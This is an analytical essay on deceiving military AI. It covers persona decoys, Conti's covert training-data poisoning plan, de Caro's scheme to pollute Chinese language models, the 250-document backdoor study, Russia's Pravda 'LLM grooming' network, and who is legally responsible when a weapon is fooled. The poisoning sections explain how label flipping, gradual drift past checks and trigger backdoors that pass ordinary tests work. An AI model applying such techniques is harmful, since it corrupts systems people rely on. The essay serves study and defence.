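The Pentagon wants to use false signals against AI as well. On 23 September 2026 it opened a request to small businesses for a "digital exhaust deception system", with bids due by 21 October, according to Military Times. Digital exhaust is the information a mobile phone gives off automatically, such as its location and identity number. An enemy with access to a phone network can use it to learn a unit's daily routine, notice a change before a mission, or locate a base from a concentration of phones, and can learn just as much if the phones suddenly go silent.

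The proposed device would send signals from several AI-generated "personas", each behaving like a real phone user. It must weigh under two pounds (0.9 kilograms), run for up to 36 hours on a battery and support at least two personas, and eventually four or more. It must at least defeat basic traffic analysis, which draws conclusions from the pattern of communications without reading their content. The eventual aim is to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI. Companies would first design the system and its algorithms, then build a prototype, and finally deliver a device the size of a Wi-Fi router for teams and one the size of a puck for individuals.

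In 1941 Japan used decoy radio signals to convince American analysts that its fleet was in home waters while the fleet sailed to Pearl Harbor. The phones would likewise keep up a normal pattern after the people had left. This is the opposite of Lopez's proposal to flood enemy software with nonsense, because a persona works only if it looks ordinary.

A persona is also harder to fake than a gun, because a phone may have to look real for weeks, while Red's decoy guns at Zhurihe had to look real only until Blue fired. Four personas in one box always share the same location, unlike four real people. Someone has to recharge the box, and if the signals stop every 36 hours, the gaps form another pattern. An enemy that identifies a few of the devices could use their signals to train a model to find the rest. The Pentagon has so far only asked for designs, so there is no evidence on how well anyone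 can solve these problems.

### Does AI favour those who hide or those who seek?

Around 2000 the American admiral Bill Owens predicted that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Some people later had similar hopes for AI. The Washington Times (2019) quoted a Chinese military article that predicted the side with better algorithms would disperse the "battlefield fog" caused by slow data processing.

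War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* argues the reverse. It answered a call for ideas from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which finished its work in 2021. It argues mainly that the side hiding its forces has better data than the side looking for them. An army can record its own tanks and radios as often as it likes and train software to imitate them. The enemy has to learn to recognize them from incomplete observations, some of which may be fake.

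The method it proposes uses a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes, another classifies examples as real or fake, and each improves by training against the other. Armies could use such networks to design false sensor signatures, or signals that neither people nor software can make sense of. A "fog of war machine" would plan where to place the decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment. The enemy would then have to combine reports from many sensors into tracks of many targets. Software does this with approximations that sometimes fail, and a deceiver could look for those cases.

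The article's view of the limits of machine learning predates today's models, but its argument about data doesn't depend on that view. The article acknowledges that deception has drawbacks. It takes troops and equipment away from fighting, and a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than none.

Recent evidence also shows how much AI can help to find military forces. Three days before the attack on Iran in February 2026, a Chinese start-up began publishing AI-labelled satellite images of American forces in the Middle East. By 1 March it had listed about 2,500 American military assets, according to UDN. Nobody has reported how many of the labels were wrong or marked decoys. In Taiwan, Chang (張) warns in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* that Chinese decision-support systems can infer missing parts of the battlefield picture and so expose forces that Taiwan is trying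 to hide. He recommends using polluted data and tactical lures against those systems, the same methods that PLA writers recommend against American ones.

Burdette and colleagues (2026), in an essay that China's Global Times published in translation, expect AI to help both sides. They think the outcome will depend less on who has the most advanced sensors than on who can deploy sensors or deception on a larger scale. The decoy example supports part of this, since Red could offset a fivefold improvement in Blue's ability to reject decoys by using five times as many. But the outcome probably also depends on how long a deception has to last. A gun battery may need to confuse the enemy for one night, but a permanent base must do so for years while the enemy keeps collecting examples and retraining its software.

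## Corrupting the data an adversary learns from: two American proposals of 2025

Decoys work until the enemy has seen enough of them to retrain its software. A force can delay this by controlling what the enemy collects. In peacetime it can do so without touching the enemy's computers, by choosing which equipment and signals to show. Two American proposals from 2025 would go further by putting corrupted data into the data the enemy collects.

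### Signals held back until war

Military training data are scarce, and they are biased even when no opponent has tampered with them. If an army has 10,000 images of a common enemy tank and 40 of a rare missile launcher, a classifier that labelled every image "tank" would be wrong only 0.4% of the time, so training does little to teach it what the launcher looks like. Most of the images also come from peacetime, when crews drive around familiar training grounds and leave much of their camouflage in storage.

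An opponent can add to the bias by keeping things hidden. Electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, has an established method for this. Wartime reserve modes are ways of operating a radar, radio or other system that its owner keeps off the air until war. The term appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.1*, an American electronic warfare manual that newer doctrine replaced in 2020.

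A military aircraft's warning receiver identifies a radar by measuring its signal. According to the German electronics company Rohde & Schwarz, the usual measurements include the centre frequency, the bandwidth and the interval between pulses. In the traditional design, the receiver compares these with a library of known radars, and a match can trigger a countermeasure. Suppose reconnaissance aircraft have for years recorded a missile radar sending a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, and the library lists it that way. On the first day of war, the radar switches to a pulse every 400 microseconds on another frequency. The receiver finds no match or picks the wrong radar, and jamming designed for the old signal may do nothing. JED's *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022), an article on test equipment, describes fixed libraries as vulnerable to this kind of change.

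A machine-learning model trained on the same recordings has the same problem, because the reserve mode is outside its training distribution. A standard classifier may do worse than a library, since it can't return "no match".

Learning in the field could help more. Under the Cold War approach, responding to a new signal took months, according to Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines*. The defence company BAE developed a handheld sensor for DARPA that uses machine learning to classify new signals on the battlefield. If such sensors work as BAE hopes, a reserve mode will protect its user for a much shorter time.

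Secrecy also creates problems for the owner. Crews can practise a reserve mode only where nobody can record it, such as in a simulator or a shielded building, so they may first discover its faults in combat. The owner also has to decide when to reveal it, as Britain did with chaff. Appearances are harder to keep secret than signals, because a satellite can photograph a truck whenever it leaves its shed, whereas operators can often change a radar's signal through software. An army can more easily keep back something it adds to the truck later, such as a paint scheme or a set of covers.

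### Conti's case for covert poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to corrupt its adversaries' training data before a war begins. He argued for this in a personal capacity in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the Lieber Institute's West Point website about the law of war. The aim is to make an enemy drone built to recognise military vehicles misidentify American ones, or to make reconnaissance software misread the terrain or the position of forces. Conti says poisoning may make errors more likely, especially alongside camouflage and decoys, but he doesn't promise any particular error.

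Conti relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence, for legal authority. Title 50 defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the American role. The president has to approve each operation in a document called a finding, and the government has to notify Congress. In Conti's plan, intelligence agencies would lead the work with technical help from the Pentagon. He cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a precedent for this cooperation.

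Conti's statutory argument is plausible, since secretly sabotaging a military model is an attempt to influence military conditions abroad. His other main support, a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, is weaker. He acknowledges that the manual defines no specific cyber techniques, and permission to study a foreign system does not include permission to damage it. The authority would therefore have to come from the president's finding. Title 50 settles only who in Washington may approve the operation, so whether it is lawful internationally would remain a separate question. The bin Laden raid is also an imperfect precedent, because it ended in one night and the president announced it, whereas a poisoned model could stay in service for years.

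Conti argues that poisoning costs the attacker relatively little but forces the defender to spend heavily on checking data. He adds that the United States could deny involvement and that the damage would be in place before any fighting started. He wants planners to follow the law of war's main principles even in peacetime, when he thinks they don't strictly apply. They would poison only models with a military purpose, and any trigger would work only in clearly defined military situations.

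Conti acknowledges the risks. Adversaries could poison American models in return, and he considers the United States particularly exposed because its armed forces and their suppliers use open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. An adversary might also keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroyed things. If that system then killed civilians, the adversary could blame the United States, especially if it found signs of tampering. Conti leaves open who would be legally responsible for the deaths. He also accepts that poisoning could reduce trust in AI worldwide, but he thinks protecting American troops justifies it.

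Two of his aims conflict, as in the Marine trial. He wants the enemy's software to make errors, but he also wants the enemy to lose confidence in it and go back to slower human decisions. An enemy that notices the poisoning can retrain the model. A well-placed rumour of poisoning might discredit the software just as well, even if no data had been corrupted.

Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the enemy's side would be the most reliable way to deliver corrupted data, though also the most difficult and dangerous. In support, he notes, citing Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*, that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay after graduating. Graduates who stay aren't working in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is of limited help to his argument.

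### How poisoning changes a model

Label flipping is the simplest of the techniques that Conti names. The attacker changes the labels on some training examples, for instance from "launcher" to "lorry", and the model learns the wrong answer along with the right one. To estimate the effect, take all the training examples that closely resemble a certain input. Let n be the number with honest labels and k the number with the attacker's label. A model that fits its training data well will give the attacker's answer a share of roughly

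k / (n + k)

of its confidence. Real networks only approximate this, because they also generalise from less similar examples.

If the collection has 1,000 similar images of a launcher and the attacker relabels 100 of them (10%), the model becomes a little less confident but still classifies the object as a launcher. The attacker would have to relabel more than half to change the classification, and anyone who looked through the images would probably notice. The direction of the change also matters, because relabelling launchers as lorries makes the model miss launchers, while relabelling lorries as launchers could get civilian drivers killed. A general campaign to degrade the model might do both. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the images but leaves the labels correct, so a person who checks only the labels finds nothing wrong.

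Gradual poisoning targets systems that keep learning from new data. Suppose a system updates its estimate of normal air traffic each month, and its owner rejects any monthly change of more than 2%. An attacker who shifts the estimate by 1% of its original value each month passes every check, and after two years the estimate has moved by 24%. The owner can stop this by also comparing new data with the original data. With the same 2% limit, that check would catch the change in the third month.

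To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds examples that pair a rare trigger, such as an unusual mark or phrase, with a chosen answer. Since the trigger never appears in the honest data, n is zero and the attacker's share is k / k, or 100%, however large the rest of the collection is. The attacker only needs k to be large enough for the model to learn the connection.

A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because those tests don't contain the trigger. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain it, e the model's error rate on other inputs, and b its error rate on inputs with the trigger. The test then measures an error of

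(1 − q) · e + q · b

When q is zero, the result is e, the same as for a sound model, even if the trigger causes an error every time. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help. The tester has to know the trigger, search the model for one, or find the corrupted examples.

On a battlefield, the trigger also has to be visible to the enemy's sensor. Every vehicle that relies on it must carry a mark large enough for a drone to make out, which was the difficulty with RAND's printed patches.

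### Polluting the models China uses

Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, proposed a broader campaign in *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence*, a 2025 opinion piece in C4ISRNET. He wants the United States to pollute the data behind Chinese language models, look for flaws caused by how Chinese institutions work, exploit the biases of China's leaders, and destroy the hardware that AI runs on.

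Only the pollution plan is specific to AI. De Caro compares it with chaff. The United States would give its weapons names that already mean something else, so that searches for them would turn up irrelevant material. He suggests calling the Air Force's next fighter "Stormy Daniels", and imagines Chinese soldiers wasting time on pictures unrelated to aircraft. In a more elaborate version, the names would combine well-known brands with everyday words, and a media agency would spread them by advertising the supposed products. He adds that even systems with no internet connection could take in the pollution when their owners update them with online material.

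His own examples count against the naming trick, because the odd names still lead to the aircraft. He notes that a search for "Flying Prostitute" leads to the B-26 bomber of the Second World War, and that "Tonopah" together with "Goatsucker" leads to the F-117 stealth fighter. Language models are also good at using the surrounding words to work out which meaning of a name applies, so a mention of radar cross-sections would usually show that the name doesn't refer to an actress.

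The comparison with chaff is also weak because a developer can leave a web page out of the training data, whereas a German radar operator couldn't refuse the echoes from the foil. Pollution also has to compete with accurate text. For a famous fighter, n in the formula above is enormous, so the attacker would need a huge amount of false text to change what a model has learned. For an obscure system, n may be close to zero, and a few false documents could be enough. De Caro's method would therefore probably work better with plausible lies about little-known equipment than with noise about famous equipment.

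De Caro bases his argument about flaws in Chinese institutions on Conway's Law, the computer scientist Melvin Conway's observation that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. De Caro adds that the more dogmatic the design team, the easier its work is to sabotage. His evidence is that the image generator in Google's Gemini produced Black Nazi soldiers and female Asian popes when it launched in February 2024. He blames the programmers' dogma and expects worse from indoctrinated young officers in the PLA. But Conway's Law applies to any software, and an opponent needs errors that the developers don't notice, whereas Gemini's were so obvious that the public found them at once.

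The section on leaders is about research policy. Hitler's hatred of "Jewish physics" held back German nuclear research, and de Caro expects Xi Jinping's biases to do similar damage. He singles out Xi's haste over "informatization", which he says means AI. In PLA usage, the term mainly refers to computers and networks, and the word for AI is "intelligentized". Haste could still lead developers to skip tests, but de Caro doesn't explain how the United States could cause or exploit this.

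Bias among China's leaders could affect its military AI if officers had to write training simulations in which the PLA always wins. That would worsen the weakness of simulated data that Jacob Simpson described. De Caro doesn't develop this point.

In his final section, he recommends attacking the cooling and power supplies of data centres and burning out drones' chips with microwaves. These attacks target electronics and would work equally well on computers that run no AI. In the version on C4ISRNET, he also mentions the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists and writes that some advances in AI "may be dealt with in similar fashion". That proposal is about assassination, which has even less to do with how models fail.

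### The 250-document study

Neither proposal cites an experiment showing that a small amount of corrupted data can influence a large model. Seven months after de Caro's article, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this to date, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

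The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers then gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

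With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

This roughly matches the formula for backdoors. None of the clean text contained the trigger, so adding more of it didn't counteract the poison. The failure with 100 documents shows that a model also needs a minimum number of examples to learn the connection, a condition the formula leaves out.

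The planted behaviour was only gibberish, which would alert a headquarters that something was wrong, so this backdoor could disable a system but not mislead its users. In a smaller set of experiments, the team trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, which is no more deceptive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors like these survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Anthropic adds that nobody yet knows whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing faulty code.

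The team also tested a more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the total, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would find this harder in practice. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer might later collect, but fine-tuning data often come from contractors, whom the attacker would have to infiltrate.

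The main result is more relevant to de Caro's proposal than to Conti's. A target detector might learn from 20,000 images that engineers have chosen and labelled themselves. In that collection, 250 poisoned images would be more than 1%, and a team could check every image. Chinese language models presumably learn from public text that nobody can read in full. But the study supports only part of de Caro's plan. It shows that a few documents can plant a response to a phrase that appears nowhere else, while he wants to confuse models about subjects that many other people write about.

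### Russia's Pravda network

Russia may already have tried something like de Caro's plan. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Because so few people read the sites, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that their purpose was to influence AI and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told an audience there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide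 AI".

Two audits from the following spring reached very different conclusions about whether it was working. One was *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The other was *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a research note by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Alyukov's team put 13 questions to each of four chatbots, asking every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland.

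| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or carried out | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers with a link to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the method. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the answer repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues asked direct questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for not distinguishing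 answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second criticism seems only partly fair, because NewsGuard's published rules put debunks in a separate category.

NewsGuard's figures also don't show that the Pravda network caused the errors. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. The same claims also circulated on other Russian sites. In July 2024, NewsGuard had tested chatbots on false claims from a different Russian operation and found that they repeated the claims 32% of the time. The 2025 rate was about the same, although the earlier test hadn't focused on Pravda.

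The averages in the other audit understate how often Microsoft's Copilot linked to Pravda. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 28 came from Copilot and six from xAI's Grok-2. None were answers to the three broad questions, which were on subjects that major news outlets had covered. Copilot therefore linked to Pravda in 28 of its 80 answers to the narrower questions, or 35%. Most of those 28 answers cast doubt on the claim, and across all the chatbots only four answers used a Pravda link to support one. Google's Gemini gave two thirds of the false answers and never linked to Pravda.

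Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject uses whatever it finds. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions, not only obscure ones. This isn't a strong test, because anyone trying to influence chatbots would succeed first on obscure subjects, where a few false pages have little competition. Grooming could therefore produce the same pattern as data voids. The team acknowledges that a campaign could target data voids but doubts that Pravda does, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject.

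NewsGuard's own editor also uses the idea of data voids. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes a false Russian story that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. No such instructor existed, and searches for the name had previously led mainly to an obscure 19th-century immigrant. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact. The two sides largely agree on how false stories reach chatbots, but disagree on how often it happens and whether Russia plans it. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the question because it sells debunks of false claims to AI companies.

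When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites because the network had been blocked. They still repeated Russian claims, but now linked to other propaganda sites that carried them.

Neither audit shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data. A chatbot that links to a recent article has usually found it through a live search. False pages can affect such searches at once, but only until the company blocks them, while a false association learned in training may last as long as the model. Pravda material could also reach training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training.

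An intelligence officer would be more exposed than an ordinary user. Officers often ask about a particular village, commander or air-defence unit, and it is on such narrow subjects that an opponent can most easily be the only source. They may also work in a language with few reliable sources. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in languages such as Finnish, Danish and Gaelic.

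### Getting in, and knowing whether it worked

Access limits Conti's plan more than the number of examples does. Suppose each of four steps has an even chance of happening: an agent gets corrupted images into a Chinese military collection, the images survive cleaning, engineers use them in the model that reaches the field, and that model is still in service when war begins. The chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. These odds are invented, but a real operation would depend on the same four steps.

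The attacker would also find it hard to learn whether the poisoning had worked. It could test the backdoor on a substitute model of its own, but showing the trigger to a real enemy drone in peacetime might reveal the backdoor. A commander who doesn't know whether the enemy's drones have the backdoor can't responsibly rely on it to protect a column of trucks. A commander who uses decoys can see whether the enemy fires at them. Poisoning could still be a useful addition to a plan that works without it.

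Unlike the attacker in the Go experiments, a poisoner has to act before seeing the finished model, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. It also notes that attackers' main limitation was already getting their material into the training set, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

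Armed forces already check their data to some extent. Breaking Defense reports on the Pentagon's large effort to collect and clean its training data, and on an expert's fear that an adversary might corrupt it. An owner can also keep provenance records, which show where each example came from and who has handled it. Comparing a file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with an earlier one shows whether the file has changed.

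These records can't show that a file was genuine to begin with. An engineer who works for the enemy can enter a false image, label it and sign for it in the usual way. This is a good reason to think Conti is right about insiders. The owner can make this harder by having two people label each image separately. It can also train a second model without one contributor's data and investigate when the two models give different results on certain inputs. Provenance records help less with public text. A developer can use only trusted sites, but it then loses much of the material that makes a large language model useful.

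An enemy that finds a backdoor could keep the discovery secret, remove the fault from its drones and study a copy of the poisoned model to work out the trigger. Vehicles marked with that trigger would then be the easiest to find. Discovery before a war could itself cause a crisis.

### Poison that returns to the attacker

False text on the public web reaches American developers as well as Chinese ones. The 250-document study suggests that an American company couldn't count on its larger collection of clean text to dilute the poison. If two companies train on the same poisoned documents, both models may learn the backdoor. Conti's warning about American reliance on commercial and open-source data applies here, since a fault planted for Chinese models could reach the Pentagon through a supplier.

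The attacker could give friendly developers a list of the poisoned pages to leave out. But the list could leak from any company that received it, and China would then know exactly which pages to remove. The list would also go out of date as other websites copied, translated or summarised the pages. Poison in a closed military collection is less likely to spread, though it could if the laboratory later published the data or released a model trained on them.

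Even without a language model, De Caro's ambiguous names would cause trouble for American mechanics and allied officers, who would have to look up the same fighter under the same misleading name.

False information can also return through people. Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support claims for which they had no other evidence. If a chatbot had picked up such a claim from Russian propaganda, an official in Moscow could mistake its answer for independent confirmation.

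Reserve modes avoid this problem, because a signal that nobody has transmitted can't contaminate anyone's data. But they create a smaller problem for the owner. Unless engineers secretly add the signal to the training data for friendly systems, those systems may treat the radar as unknown on the first day of the war.

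## Who answers for the harm when a weapon is fooled

Aaron Conti left open who would be responsible if an adversary's weapon killed civilians after the United States had corrupted the weapon's training data. Jonathan Kwik, who studies international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has proposed an answer that covers both data poisoning and adversarial inputs. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) imagines a soldier about to put on glasses with a pattern that makes an enemy weapon misread its sensor data. Whether wearing them is an attack matters because "attack" is a technical term in the law of war, and whoever carries one out has duties towards civilians that a soldier who merely hides does not have.

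*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik's Articles of War post on the Lieber Institute's website, gives a hypothetical example. An occupier's enemy prints toy turtles with a pattern that makes the software in the occupier's automatic sentry guns classify the toys as rifles. A vendor hands out the turtles at a market in the occupied town. The guns, which had never mistaken the townspeople for soldiers, shoot dozens of them on their way home.

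Kwik based the toy on a real 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle even when researchers turned it around. He thinks the massacre could happen with existing technology. That may be too confident, since RAND's printed patches worked far worse outdoors than on a computer. But cruder tricks can also turn a weapon on the wrong people, so the legal question remains even if the toy wouldn't work.

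### When a countermeasure becomes an attack

Most countermeasures are lawful ruses. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. If a laser-guided bomb loses its target in a smokescreen and lands elsewhere, the attacker is still the side that dropped the bomb, not the soldiers who laid the smoke. The attacker has to follow three main rules. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means taking practical steps to reduce that harm, such as checking the target again or waiting until a street is empty.

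A side that is not attacking has lighter duties. It must still take constant care to spare civilians and do what it can to protect those near its own forces, but it doesn't have to weigh the harm its countermeasure may cause against the military gain. Kwik worries that each side will call the other the attacker, and that neither will take the precautions required of an attacker.

Calling a pair of glasses an attack seems odd, because the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence. Lawyers had the same difficulty with hacking, since computer code isn't violent either. Many now treat a cyber operation as an attack if whoever carried it out could foresee that it would injure people or damage objects.

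The Oslo Manual, a non-binding set of rules that international experts published in 2020, covers hackers who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it. A hacker takes over the attacker's duties if he chooses the weapon's targets or wants it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If he only foresees indiscriminate fire, he does not take over those duties, though he may breach lighter ones. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, uses the term "parry" for diverting a weapon without choosing what it hits. In his view, the weapon's user keeps the attacker's duties in that case.

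Kwik goes further than either. Under his test, someone who fools a weapon takes over the attacker's duties if they can foresee that the weapon will cause harm as a result. He reasons that even a careful user may not notice a pattern that people can't see, so the deceiver may be the only one in a position to protect the civilians nearby. The user still has to make the weapon as hard to fool as possible, monitor it and intervene if it starts to misfire.

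### A hidden truck, a wasted shot and a crowded market

Suppose the stripes on a Russian truck do make a Ukrainian drone overlook it. The paint reduces violence, so it would ordinarily count as camouflage, not an attack. Some lawyers also count serious interference with an enemy's military capacity as an attack. Kwik points out that even under that definition, the painter would have to do little to protect civilians, because hiding a truck adds little risk to them. If Ukraine responded with a broader detector that flagged more civilian vehicles, Ukraine would be responsible for that choice.

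Suppose a pattern makes a swarm of drones detect tanks where there are none. The deceiver wants the drones to waste their munitions and doesn't care whether those hit a tree or a bus. Boothby would probably call this a parry. Under Kwik's test, the answer depends on what the deceiver can foresee, and so largely on the place. To use invented figures, suppose the pattern diverts 20 munitions. In empty desert, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a civilian, so the expected number of deaths is 0.02. In a town, where the chance might be one in five, it is four. The deceiver in the town would have to weigh those four expected deaths against the military gain and take feasible steps to reduce them.

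The test is harder to defend for ordinary decoys. A plywood gun in a village square also draws fire onto nearby houses. Lawyers have traditionally called it a ruse, though placing it there may breach the duty to protect one's own civilians. Kwik treats machine-readable patterns more strictly because the weapon's user can't detect them, but the user may not be able to detect a good decoy either. Consistency would seem to require the same test for both, which would put new duties on every army that uses decoys near homes.

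The turtles are the easiest case, because their makers wanted the guns to shoot civilians. The Oslo Manual and Kwik both treat the makers as attackers, and the makers may be guilty of a war crime. The occupier also bears some responsibility, since it must stop the guns as soon as it learns that they are killing townspeople. If the makers had instead turned the guns on the occupier's soldiers, they would have been attacking a lawful target, but they would still have had to consider any civilians in the line of fire.

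A test based on foresight gives a deceiver a reason not to find out what the trick will do. An army that makes a weapon less accurate, without knowing how its accuracy will suffer or when it will be used, can say that it foresaw nothing in particular. Kwik accepts that such an army may have only the lighter duties. Articles of War describes an extreme case in which a deceiver slips false members into a swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves. Both sides may then be unable to predict what the swarm will do, even if they want to.

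Proving what a deceiver foresaw is also difficult. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique. A backdoor, for instance, gives such close control over the weapon that its maker almost certainly wanted the result. But usually only the weapon's user can examine the software afterwards, and the deceiver may already have removed the pattern that fooled it. This lack of evidence matters less for Kwik's main aim, which is to tell commanders who want to obey the law what their duties are.

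### Conti's military triggers

Conti wants to protect civilians by confining triggers to military situations. Under Kwik's test, that precision would make the United States more likely to count as the attacker, because a planner who chooses when a fault appears can foresee much of what follows. American officers therefore couldn't use such a trigger and leave the precautions to the enemy. Precise triggers are still better for civilians than general sabotage, so this isn't a reason to avoid them.

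A trigger also determines when the fault appears, but not what the weapon does next. A mark on an American vehicle might keep an enemy drone from targeting it, but the drone may then select another target, possibly a bus. Conti's post for the Lieber Institute recommends some methods that don't use a trigger, such as flipping labels or gradually distorting data. Planners can't be sure where an adversary will use a poisoned model or what data the adversary will share.

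Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues that poisoned data rarely stay in one military system. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he points out that armed forces and civilian bodies share and reuse datasets, so the damage could spread to medical or humanitarian systems. He gives no example of this happening.

White also points out that the law of war applies mainly once an armed conflict exists, and that an act from years earlier doesn't come under that law just because it causes harm during a war. Kwik thinks poisoning long before use is often too remote from the harm to count as an attack. A government that poisons data in peacetime may therefore have neither set of duties.

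White looks for a limit in the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of humanitarian principles and public conscience in cases no treaty covers. He acknowledges that most lawyers confine this clause to armed conflict as well, and that it gives no detailed rules. The clause could support an argument for restraint but would be hard to enforce.

### The false medical convoy

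The ban on perfidy limits even well-planned deceptions. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that the law of war protects someone, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian can all be perfidy. The United States has not joined the treaty and takes a narrower view of capture, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE.

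A separate rule protects signs such as the red cross and the flag of truce. An army that raises a white flag only to gain time breaks this rule even if nobody comes to harm, but it doesn't break the ban in Article 37, which requires a death, an injury or a capture.

Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei of Monash University, applies Article 37 to a hypothetical convoy. At dusk, a surveillance system detects vehicles on a contested road. They transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies them as medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts this. Minutes later the vehicles, which carry no people, launch loitering munitions that kill or injure the defenders. No human on the defending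 side had believed the convoy was medical.

White, Kwik and Velenczei think this is perfidy. They accept that software has no beliefs and can't trust anyone, but they define reliance by what the system does. If a false sign of protection causes a system to hold fire as the law requires, the system has relied on that sign. The intent to betray must come from the people who designed or directed the deception.

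Their main argument is a "compliance paradox". The more reliably an army's software respects signs of protection, the more easily an enemy can exploit it by faking them. If such fakes were lawful, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore the signs, and real ambulances would lose their protection. Automation could make the damage worse, because one false code may work against a whole fleet.

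The opposing view relies mainly on the wording of the treaty. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, argues that an "adversary" is a person or a group of people, because nobody can kill or injure an object. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime and the American rule for military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". He adds that a computer only does what its programming determines. Price also thinks the law shouldn't relieve armies of the duty to guard their own systems. It lets them use passwords stolen from an enemy, for example, because protecting them is the enemy's responsibility.

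Price takes his main example from the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law of cyber warfare. An attacker sends malware to an official's pacemaker, disguised as an update from the manufacturer, and the pacemaker accepts it and later kills him. Most of the experts called this perfidy, but some disagreed because no human had trusted the update. Price sides with the minority. He concedes it is awkward that, on his view, the same malware and the same death would be perfidy if the official had first had to tap "accept" on his phone.

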